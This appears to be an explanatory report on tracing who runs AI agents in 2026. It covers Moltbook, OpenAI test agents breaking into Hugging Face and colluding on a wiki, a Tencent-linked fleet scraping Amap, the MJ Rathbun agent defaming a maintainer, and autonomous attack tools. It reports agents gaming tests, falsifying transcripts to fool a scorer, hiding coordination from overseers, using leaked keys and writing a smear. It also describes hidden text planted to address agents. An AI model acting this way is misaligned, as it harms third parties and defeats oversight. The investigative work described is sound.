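Security firms have counted installations whose control panel, called the gateway, was open to the internet. Censys found about 21,600 at the end of January 2026, and SecurityScorecard reported more than 135,000 in February. Some of the increase must be real growth, and some may come from different search methods. Both counts mostly cover carelessly installed gateways, since a gateway set up as intended accepts connections only from its own machine and outside scans cannot find it. A gateway can also run several agents, or sit unused after its owner loses interest.

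HUMAN found that traffic from exposed gateways ranged from routine automation to clear abuse. Some of it consisted of fake visits made to look as if they came from social media, and some probed websites for hidden directories. HUMAN also documented malware, adapted for OpenClaw, that stole access keys and agents' identity data, which could let a thief pose as someone else's agent.

### Moltbook

On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site billed as a social network for AI agents that humans were welcome to observe. Most early members were OpenClaw agents. An owner pointed an agent to a page of instructions, and the agent registered itself. Its heartbeat then prompted it to return every few hours to read and post. Within days the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Some appeared to be founding a religion or discussing how to talk without humans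 listening.

The security firm Wiz then found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. The records showed about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The site had no effective limit on registrations, and Gal Nagli of Wiz said that his own agent had registered 500,000 accounts. If all of those were still in the total, they made up a third of the supposed agents. Moltbook also did not check that an account belonged to an AI, so a person could post by sending the site a simple command.

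Some people posed as agents on Moltbook, so observers had to work out which of the apparent agents were human. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, traced three widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to accounts linked to people who were marketing messaging apps for agents, and the third showed a post that did not exist. MIT Technology Review found that a post the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had shared with some amazement was also an advertisement by a human.

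David Holtz of Columbia University studied Moltbook's first three and a half days and found 6,159 agents that had posted or commented, a tiny fraction of the registrations the site soon claimed. More than nine in ten comments received no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact copies of a few templates.

Ning Li of Tsinghua University used the heartbeat, the timer that wakes an agent, to estimate how many accounts were acting on their own. An agent woken by the timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while one whose owner keeps stepping in should post in bursts. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. It is about 0.02 for gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours, and about 1 for gaps of 0.1, 9.0, 0.3 and 6.6 hours, although both sets average four hours.

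By this measure, 15.3% of the active accounts looked autonomous and 54.8% looked as if people were influencing them, with the rest in between. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours during the study, and accounts with irregular timing were the first to come back, which is consistent with people operating them. Li could not trace any of six episodes that had made the site famous to a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts had written about a third of all the comments.

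Timing is an imperfect test. A ten-line script with no AI in it can post every four hours and would count as autonomous. An agent that replies whenever someone mentions it would post irregularly even while its owner slept. The test also cannot detect an owner who wrote "start a religion" in the agent's instructions and then left it alone. Li's percentages are best read as strong evidence that people were involved in much of what happened on Moltbook, and as a rough guide to how much. Meta bought the site in March 2026.

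### From requests to agents

Traffic counts identify AI mainly by the user-agent string, a name that a program sends with each request, and any program can send any name. In *Cloudflare*, a column about his own website, Manic (2026) reports that his largest "AI crawler" was a scanner using a non-profit's name while looking for passwords and keys. HUMAN found that a significant portion of the requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' infrastructure. Such false names inflate the counts for both AI traffic overall and the named companies.

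Checking network addresses removes many impostors, but only for services that publish their addresses. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) compared the names in its server logs with the official lists and could verify most of the large crawlers. It could not verify requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, makes from users' own computers, and it notes that some AI agents use no recognisable name. A few large companies have begun to sign their agents' requests cryptographically, but this helps identify only those companies' agents.

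Agents that use an ordinary browser and don't identify themselves can be counted as human. The source of a request can help identify them. In DataDome's sample of Muse's traffic, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and similar infrastructure, which few people browse from. This wouldn't help identify an agent running on a home computer. Many sites also miss much cruder programs. When DataDome sent ten kinds of simulated bot to popular websites, 65.3% of the sites failed to detect any of them. The company has a commercial interest in publishing that result, but if it is even roughly right, a site owner's own count of bots is a poor guide to who has visited.

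Even perfect detection would count only requests, not the tasks behind them. Sandi Besen of IBM Research says a research agent may run about 20 searches to answer one question. DataDome recorded 58.2 million requests from agentic browsers in September. At 20 requests a task, that would be 2.9 million tasks, or about 97,000 a day. At 200 a task, it would be about 9,700 a day. DataDome sees only its own customers' sites, so the total across the web must be higher.

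Estimating the number of operators from the number of tasks requires another guess, because one person may start a single agent a month while another keeps dozens running. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook who had written a report on agentic traffic acknowledged in Fortune (2026) that there were "a lot of missing pieces of information", although he thought most of the observed data pointed to more bot activity. Several companies' figures show this growth, but none can be used to estimate how many agents have an operator nobody can identify, because visits from an agent that hides successfully look human.

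## Agents traced to AI companies from public records

Some agents leave enough traces for people to work out which company was running them. In 2026 investigators did this for agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, agents that had been leaving one another messages on an old German-language wiki since May, and agents that queried a Chinese map service that autumn. OpenAI acknowledged that the Hugging Face and wiki agents were its own. The map agents probably belonged to Tencent, but the evidence for that is weaker.

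OpenAI and Hugging Face solved the July case by comparing their private records. Outsiders did most of the investigating in the other cases. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, found the wiki. Another group, the Swarmchasers, found the map agents and published a preliminary report on them at a hackathon. Transluce, a non-profit AI safety organisation, traced agents to government and university websites. None of these groups could see an AI company's internal logs, so they relied on records that websites make public.

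### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what the company knew on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion that had spread over a weekend, and it concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole operation from many short-lived sandboxes. It knew which credentials the intruder had taken, but not which model was behind the agents, or even whether it was a vendor's model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model.

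Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness. OpenAI was running it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI later published its own chronology in a technical report, which is combined with Hugging Face's below.

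| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags odd network activity. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and decide not to stop the run. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of an internal software server, and takes the server offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
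| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without naming a suspect. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run. They see no connection to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and the two companies compare evidence. |
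| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were involved. |

The comparison on 20 July produced three matches. Two of the credentials that OpenAI found were ones Hugging Face had already replaced in response to the intrusion. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server, and an account with another company that OpenAI's agents had used for storage. The credentials alone would have left some doubt, because the agents had found some of their credentials exposed on the internet, where another intruder could also have found them. But the three matches together are hard to explain unless OpenAI's agents were the intruders.

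OpenAI could probably have made the connection sooner. Besides the alerts in the table, an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages.

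### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Hugging Face's investigators thought that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 of the agents' actions and describes the entire intrusion that way. OpenAI had said much the same in its first statement on 21 July, calling the models "hyperfocused on finding a solution".

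Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) read the agents' reasoning and came to a somewhat different view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. To them, the agents seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how the test's scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

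ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for another way to pass, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. But they had also read the paper, which led them to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the answer improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead they spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face partly to look for records of other runs that would show how the scorer worked.

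Nobody could have inferred that false belief from Hugging Face's logs, because an agent looking for solutions and an agent looking for information about a scorer would search many of the same datasets. In both accounts, though, the agents wanted to cheat on a test and had no grievance against Hugging Face.

The agents also had different reasons for joining. They generally recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought the board's research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. One agent, which had been assigning work to hundreds of others, hoped that Hugging Face might host the programs the agents were supposed to attack, so that they could substitute easier ones. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already on the board well before the attack took part in it.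 The copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

OpenAI limited what the investigators could publish. It chose the dates they covered, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators write that, apart from the removals they mark, OpenAI took out nothing important. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. One reader on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and said investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes.

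The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the agents' motives may seem more innocent than they were. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that the agents had made while testing ways to deceive the scorer.

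### The German-language wiki

DSE wiki is 25 years old, and people had edited it only 20 times in the past decade. On 24 May 2026 AI agents began posting links there. On 16 June they started writing to one another in large numbers, and over the following week they made about 13,000 edits. The Nightingale Collective published the messages and its analysis on collusion.wiki, where it puts the total at about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names the agents gave themselves.

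Judging by the messages, each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking things up on the web. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes, then 65 seconds for a follow-up question. An agent that knew the next question in advance could use the break to find the answer. Many agents had the same questions, so they could ask each other what was coming and copy each other's results. They were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it. When the wiki's administrator began deleting the agents' pages, one agent noticed the order of the deletions and saved a backup where it would last longer.

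Many of the agents had names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Anyone can choose such a name, so the investigators also looked at network addresses, which this wiki, unlike most websites, makes public. Of roughly 17,000 edits that appeared to be by agents, 98.5% came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI relies on heavily. This only slightly narrows down who ran the agents, because Azure has many other customers.

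Requests to read the pages were stronger evidence of the agents' origin. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a request from an address that OpenAI lists for the tool its models use to open web pages. The investigators counted 380,901 requests from those addresses in June alone. Faking this on such a scale would be hard, so the agents very probably ran on OpenAI's models. But OpenAI sells access to its models, so the operator could have been one of its customers.

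The investigators answered that objection partly with timing. On 21 June, more than two months before they published anything, visitors from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI began browsing the agents' pages as a person would. The agents stopped the next day, except for some edits on 1 and 2 July. Running so many agents for six weeks would also have been expensive for an outsider. The investigators could not find the tasks in any public test, and OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried.

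Much of this evidence would also fit if the agents belonged to an OpenAI customer. OpenAI might have noticed them on the wiki and closed the customer's account, which would explain why its staff visited the pages and why the activity stopped. The cost and the apparent lack of safeguards make this explanation less likely but do not rule it out. The Collective called its own explanation a "best guess". It could not tell whether OpenAI was training or testing the agents, and it had no access to their chains of thought, which it thought would reveal much more about their motives and strategy.

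### More sites, and OpenAI's account

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reported on 9 September that other researchers had since found traces of the same agents on at least 12 more sites. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. On text-sharing sites, they had exchanged more than 100 messages while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Kenneth DeGraff, one of the researchers, found that agents had picked up access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to query an FBI crime-statistics site. The researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database.

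Two weeks later, Transluce reported on three more targets (Deutscher, 2026, *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*). It attributed the activity at an Australian health-statistics agency and at Data USA, a site that charts American government data, to OpenAI's agents. Agents had behaved similarly at the University of New Mexico's digital library, but Transluce did not conclude who had built them. This caution was sensible, because agents from different companies can arrive at the same methods. The agents that queried the Chinese map service used the same public link-scanning site as agents that Transluce had tied to OpenAI.

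OpenAI confirmed the Australian case, saying that the agents were taking an internal evaluation with questions about Australia and looked for private datasets when they could not find the answers in public sources. Accounts of what they obtained differ. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that they had downloaded non-public statistics but no patient data. Majid and colleagues, working from public records, found that agents had reached a version of the agency's site that was still in preparation, but as far as the researchers knew, the data retrieved was already public. The researchers also found signs of agents probing the websites of the Mayo Clinic, the International Energy Agency and two US agencies, the CDC and the SEC. Records left by some of the agents' methods were erased or inaccessible, so the researchers could not rule out access to sensitive data. The Australian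 agency's own logs would be better evidence of what the agents obtained there.

OpenAI was slower to speak publicly about the wiki. According to collusion.wiki, neither OpenAI's final report on Hugging Face nor METR's explicitly mentions the wiki, and Nolan reported that critics had faulted the company for not disclosing it. Later in September, Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed that its agents used a public wiki as a shared message board, so the outsiders had identified the right company. Researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the Hugging Face attack had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, which fits the outsiders' description of the agents' habits.

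### The Amap fleet

Amap, a map service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, has nearly a billion monthly users by Alibaba's account. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) presents the Swarmchasers' full findings about agents that made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap between 28 September and 8 October. The agents tried to find out, for instance, which entrance of a zoo most people navigate to. To do so, they tried to get past Amap's protections against bots, use access keys that others had left on the web, and reach systems that Alibaba had not opened to the public. Most attempts failed, but some retrieved the data, which showed that 71% of Amap's users at Chengdu Zoo went to the north gate.

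Eicher and colleagues found no evidence that the agents coordinated, so they call them a fleet rather than a swarm. The preliminary report had suggested that somebody might be testing the agents or generating tasks for them, which would explain why the agents put so much effort into zoo gates. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* describes that report, including most of the evidence about who was running the agents.

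The agents collected their results in online inboxes whose origins were publicly recorded. Of the 16 inboxes the investigators could read, 15 came from Tencent Cloud. The other came from Iraq and seemed to have been created by someone unconnected with the fleet. Nine requests from the agents' own programs arrived from Tencent Cloud in Hong Kong, through an intermediary server whose name ended in "hysandbox-ats". One reached its inbox 35 seconds before the inbox's address appeared anywhere public, so it must have come from the environment that created the inbox.

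There is good evidence that the agents ran on Tencent Cloud, but Tencent, like Microsoft, rents its machines to anyone. The case that Tencent itself operated the agents relies heavily on the server's name. Tencent's Hunyuan models go by "Hy", and Tencent holds a security certificate for internet addresses that contain "hysandbox". But whoever runs such a server chooses its name, and the addresses on the certificate lead to a different network in Beijing with no known direct connection to the fleet. Another team's tests suggested that the agents were not using the standard internet mode of the sandbox service that Tencent Cloud sells to the public, which makes it somewhat less likely that the operator was an ordinary customer. The agents' calendars also pointed to an East Asian time zone, but this fits many other operators.

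Neither Tencent nor Alibaba had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware reported on the preliminary findings. The Swarmchasers sent Tencent a list of questions. The fleet stopped for about eight hours on 5 October, the day after the preliminary report appeared, and its activity ended on 8 October. Tencent may have shut it down, or the agents may have run out of questions. In the wiki case, visits from OpenAI's addresses had helped settle a similar uncertainty.

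### Messages to a running fleet

The Swarmchasers also tried questioning the agents directly. After publishing the preliminary report, they found a message in one of the inboxes suggesting that the agents knew about it. They then added text to the report that human readers could not see but agents would read, advertising a service that would fetch web data on request. The Swarmchasers ran the service themselves, together with a Claude agent, and used it to question the fleet. As far as they know, no outsider had communicated with a running fleet of rogue agents before.

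On 7 October they asked one agent which model it was and whether it was in contact with other agents. It answered in Chinese that it was an automated research agent whose operator was checking how many entrance labels a tourist attraction had on Amap. It did not name a model. When they asked about its surroundings, it said it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox called "hysandbox" and declined to say more, citing security reasons.

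The agent's apparent admission adds little to the case against Tencent. The agent seems to have found the service through a report that already named Tencent and the sandbox, so it could have been repeating what it had just read. Its account of its purpose is believable because it matches what the agents had been doing since September, but the investigators learned little from it for the same reason. The hidden text might have been more useful as a canary if Tencent had been willing to search its logs for it.

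Contact with the agents also made later evidence harder to interpret. In the same exchange, the agent thanked the Swarmchasers for confirming its result and said that its task was complete, so they had helped it finish. The inbox message that prompted the experiment is also open to doubt. Tom's Hardware reports that a third party left a note in one of the inboxes, citing the preliminary report and telling the operator to change its infrastructure. If this was the message the Swarmchasers had seen, it shows that somebody had read their report, but not that an agent had.

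### Agents that give the wrong name

By 4 October the fleet had made 2,048 scans through the link-scanning site, and 211 of them (about 10%) were labeled "claude". Someone who found only those records might have reported the fleet to Anthropic.

The Swarmchasers think the fleet was "almost certainly not Claude". When they asked Tencent's Hy3 model which model it was and which company had trained it, it called itself Claude in 29 of 36 answers. In their early tests, Claude models never put their own name in a label. They also used two classifiers, which are programs that predict which model produced something. One gave Claude a score of 0%, and the other ranked Hy4, another Tencent model, first.

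Taken at face value, these results make the label slight evidence that the agent was not Claude, since a Tencent model seems more likely to have written it. But the tests were small, and a model's answer to a direct question may not predict how it labels a scan. Eicher and colleagues also found in their full report that Claude does put its name in a label if it has already mentioned the name in the conversation.

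A model has no reliable way to look up its own name. It learns from text that now includes many conversations with other companies' models, and some developers deliberately train on another model's answers. If "I am Claude" follows "Which model are you?" often enough in that text, the model may give the same reply. In December 2024, users noticed that V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often introduced itself as ChatGPT. A developer can train a model to give the right name, and an operator can put the name in the system prompt, but either may neglect to do so.

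The agents on the wiki correctly said they came from OpenAI. Investigators had reason to believe the name "OpenAIResearcher" because network addresses and visits by OpenAI's staff supported it. They had reason to doubt the label "claude" on the scans because tests of Tencent's models undermined it. An agent's name for itself is worth following up, but it should count for little until other evidence confirms it, because it is very easy to fake. An operator who wanted to embarrass a competitor could tell its agents to sign with the competitor's name.

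### What outsiders and insiders learned about motive

Outsiders learned a surprising amount about what the agents wanted, mainly because the agents wrote about their tasks. The wiki messages are better evidence than a list of page requests would be, because the agents were writing to collaborators and had little reason to mislead them. Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the agents did on its systems, but most of the agents' messages were on a server inside OpenAI. Hugging Face correctly inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but it was probably wrong about what they hoped to find.

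Some of the agents' conduct also looked different to people who could read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Anyone who discovered this without seeing the agents' reasoning would reasonably suspect them of hiding from their human overseers. But in every case the investigators saw, the written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer. The agents showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, even though these would have exposed them to anyone who read them.

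Even the insiders do not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how training had produced this behaviour and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. A future victim would care most about the second question, and the agents' reasoning in one incident is not enough to answer it.

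### The dispute over the word "rogue"

News reports commonly called these agents rogue, but several experts objected. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in sandboxes with extremely lax security. He said they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

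There is good evidence for both points. OpenAI says it trained the main model in the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that an unintended message board and internet access were available during this training. The evidence of negligence is that OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the same test two weeks before the attack and let the run continue.

But training an agent to do something is different from telling it to. The ExploitGym instructions said to use only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed that rule at length while looking for ways around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". If ordinary training can produce agents that knowingly break their instructions, Misra's explanation is a reason for more concern about control, because other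 developers train their models in similar ways. Better security would have kept these agents from reaching Hugging Face, but they would still have tried.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, accepts that agents can pursue a goal in ways their operator did not intend, but he warns against treating every such case as rogue AI. He told Anadolu that companies like OpenAI have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do. This is a fair reason to be careful with a company's own announcements, but that interest does not explain the wiki case very well, since outsiders revealed it and critics complained that OpenAI had kept quiet about it.

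The security expert Bruce Schneier told Anadolu that he finds the incidents increasingly hard to dismiss as publicity, because other organisations have seen similar behaviour in their tests. He does not think the agents are malicious, and compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. His "perfect example" is a reported case in which an Australian man asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class, and it hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation.

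In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators who studied the attack at OpenAI calls it a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News that an agent willing to bend rules might move to computers its developer could not switch off. None of the agents in these three cases is known to have moved to such computers.

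Much of the disagreement is about what "rogue" means. If it means acting outside what the operator authorised, the agents at Hugging Face qualify, and so do those on the wiki, since they were not supposed to write to the web at all. A stronger definition requires an agent to have lasting aims of its own, and these investigations don't show that any of them do. The Swarmchasers call the Amap agents rogue, but it is unclear whether those agents meet even the weaker definition. Nobody outside the operator has seen their instructions, and the operator could have told them to get the map data by any means.

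## Agents whose operators stayed hidden, and faults wrongly blamed on AI

Investigators used company network addresses and server names to trace agents to OpenAI and, less certainly, to Tencent. A private person who runs an agent on a home computer or a rented machine leaves far fewer traces. In the best-documented case of this kind, the operator eventually came forward, but it is still not certain why the agent behaved as it did.

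### MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun offered the project a small performance improvement through GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Matplotlib requires a person who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code. Shambaugh closed the request because of this rule and because he had written up the task as practice for beginners.

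Shambaugh describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* how the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. It had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information, and it argued that he had rejected the code because he felt threatened. The post included some invented details. In a second post, the agent listed the lessons it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable". It later apologised and continued to offer code to other projects.

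MJ Rathbun was fairly easy to identify as an AI. Willison (2026) noticed that its profile was decorated with crabs, shrimps and lobsters, the usual emblems of OpenClaw, an agent program that people run themselves. But Shambaugh could not find out which model the agent used, whose computer it ran on, or what its instructions were. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which both the owner and the agent can edit, so even the owner might not know what it currently contains. Shambaugh asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. To prove ownership, they would have to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

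A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's public activity. Shambaugh found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. A person is very unlikely to have typed all of this. But an operator needs only a few seconds to send an agent an order, so the record doesn't rule out that someone ordered the attack. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but because the agent was often answering other people, he thought the pattern mostly reflected when Americans were awake.

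The agent's own account was confused. It wrote that after the incident, its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself.

### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They called the project a "social experiment" and said they had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software.

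According to the operator, whose account Shambaugh published, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched it between models from several vendors, so any one vendor that searched its logs for MJ Rathbun would have found only part of what the agent did. The operator might not know which model wrote the attack.

The operator claimed that most of their replies to the agent were five to ten words long, such as instructions to answer a comment itself and not ask. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it to act more professionally. They did not explain why they left it running for another six days.

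They also released the SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It contained instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech, not back down when right, and not be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to bypass models' safety training. Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary the file was.

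He then gave his own odds on what had happened.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | It worked around the clock, wrote too fast for a person, apologised, and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days, and released no private logs |
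| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people had posed as agents on Moltbook |

The evidence against the third explanation is strong, but choosing between the first two is much harder. An agent would work through the night and write at the same speed whether or not its operator had ordered the attack, so those facts don't help distinguish the two. Shambaugh's figures make an undirected attack nearly four times as likely as a directed one, but that ratio has to rest on weaker evidence, such as the apology and the operator's own word. The agent's blog has a copy of SOUL.md that matches the operator's except for some missing lines at the end. But the operator could also post to that blog, so the copy there doesn't independently confirm the operator's version.

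Some observers were more sceptical. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent and noted that much of the activity on Moltbook had been human. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can call an agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The operator's file resolves that objection only if the file is genuine and complete.

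### Instructions, model or situation

Even if the operator's account is true, the instructions made a hostile response more likely. They described a proud, combative programmer, and such a character could believably write an angry blog post after a rejection. This fits the view of Shanahan and colleagues that a language model tends to stay in the character its text has established.

The operator may not have written all of those instructions. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, and the operator did not know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several of the lines, and the agent then edited the file and added others. If so, what the agent had read and done partly shaped its instructions.

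The model probably mattered too. Shambaugh argues that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked for one on their websites. This is weak evidence about the agent's model, because an agent that sets out to answer an injustice hasn't been asked to write a smear. This agent had something to object to, since Shambaugh had rejected its code partly because an AI had submitted it.

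Researchers could separate these influences by giving the same file to several models, politely rejecting their code for different reasons, and then repeating the test with OpenClaw's default file. They couldn't recreate the original incident exactly without knowing which model was running that night.

The harm to Shambaugh is the same whether or not the operator ordered the attack, and he thinks the distinction matters little to the public, because targeted harassment has become easy and hard to trace either way. But it does matter for preventing another case. If the operator ordered the attack, the problem is one malicious person. If an ordinary file of boastful instructions was enough, many other owners could unintentionally be running agents that would do the same.

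About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw about the attack took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article about the affair with quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh pointed out that readers at least knew whom to blame for the false quotations. He asked the agent's operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He had found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt.

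### exploit_agent

Criminals have better reasons than hobbyists to stay hidden, and they rarely explain themselves to their victims. On 16 November 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group published a report on a system it calls exploit_agent. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google found the system on an internet-exposed staging server, a machine used to prepare attacks. The operator had connected it to several language models, some running locally, and configured it to find and attack weaknesses in popular web software without a person approving each step. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in.

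Google said it had never before seen attackers automate this process without a human in the loop, though a person still had to set up the system. NDTV notes that Google does not explicitly link the stolen data to any attack that exploit_agent devised, so the operator could have taken some of the data by hand or with other software.

The configuration file contained comments in Russian. naTemat's *Żywy haker już niepotrzebny. Google ujawnia nowy rodzaj cyberataku AI* translates one as an instruction to enter the keys yourself, here and not in the chat. It interprets this as a person's order to the AI and says the attack probably came from Russia, though it adds that Google did not name a culprit on this basis. The comment reads more like advice to whoever was setting up the system. An AI assistant that had helped write the file might leave such a note in its user's language.

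A comment in Russian would be decent evidence that somebody involved reads Russian. It would not show where that person lives or whether a government employs them, since people speak Russian in many countries and criminals share software. Someone could also have planted the comment to mislead investigators. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* (2026) does not treat the comments as reliable proof of the operator's origin.

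Google inferred from traces of victims on the server that the operator was particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Cybersecurity360 notes that Google published no verified list of victims or total of successful intrusions. The traces show some of the targets but not why the operator chose them, which might have been because the sites were French or because they ran software the system could attack.

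The leaked files give more evidence of the operator's purpose. Some scripts explored a victim's network and kept access to it, and others removed tools that rival attackers had left behind. They suggest that the operator wanted to keep control of the machines, but they don't show why. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that such systems currently give up stealth for speed, and that Google expects stealthy espionage groups to use them selectively. This is slight evidence that the attack was ordinary crime rather than espionage.

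Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) warns that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, because anyone can download software that automates much of the work. Investigators might once have guessed from the system's complexity that a government or a large gang had built it.

### Operation Snowball

Investigators learned much more about the agent in Operation Snowball because they could read its conversations with its operator. Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malicious software, published its findings on 8 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. During a routine sweep for exposed directories, Malbear found the attacker's working directory, which contained more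 than 70 session transcripts and the agent's own reports.

The agent ran on the model DeepSeek Flash. Its operator told it, in a prompt of about 78,000 characters, to treat any refusal as a malfunction, and the transcripts contain no refusals.

After that, the operator did little. Some messages, in Chinese, said only "Go on" or "Stop". In others, the operator chose a part of the network to attack, declared three machines off limits, or asked about weaknesses the agent had listed. When security software blocked the agent, it changed its approach without being told to, and it once wrote a replacement for a tool that had stopped working. Malbear concluded that the operator had delegated the intrusion and checked on its progress from time to time.

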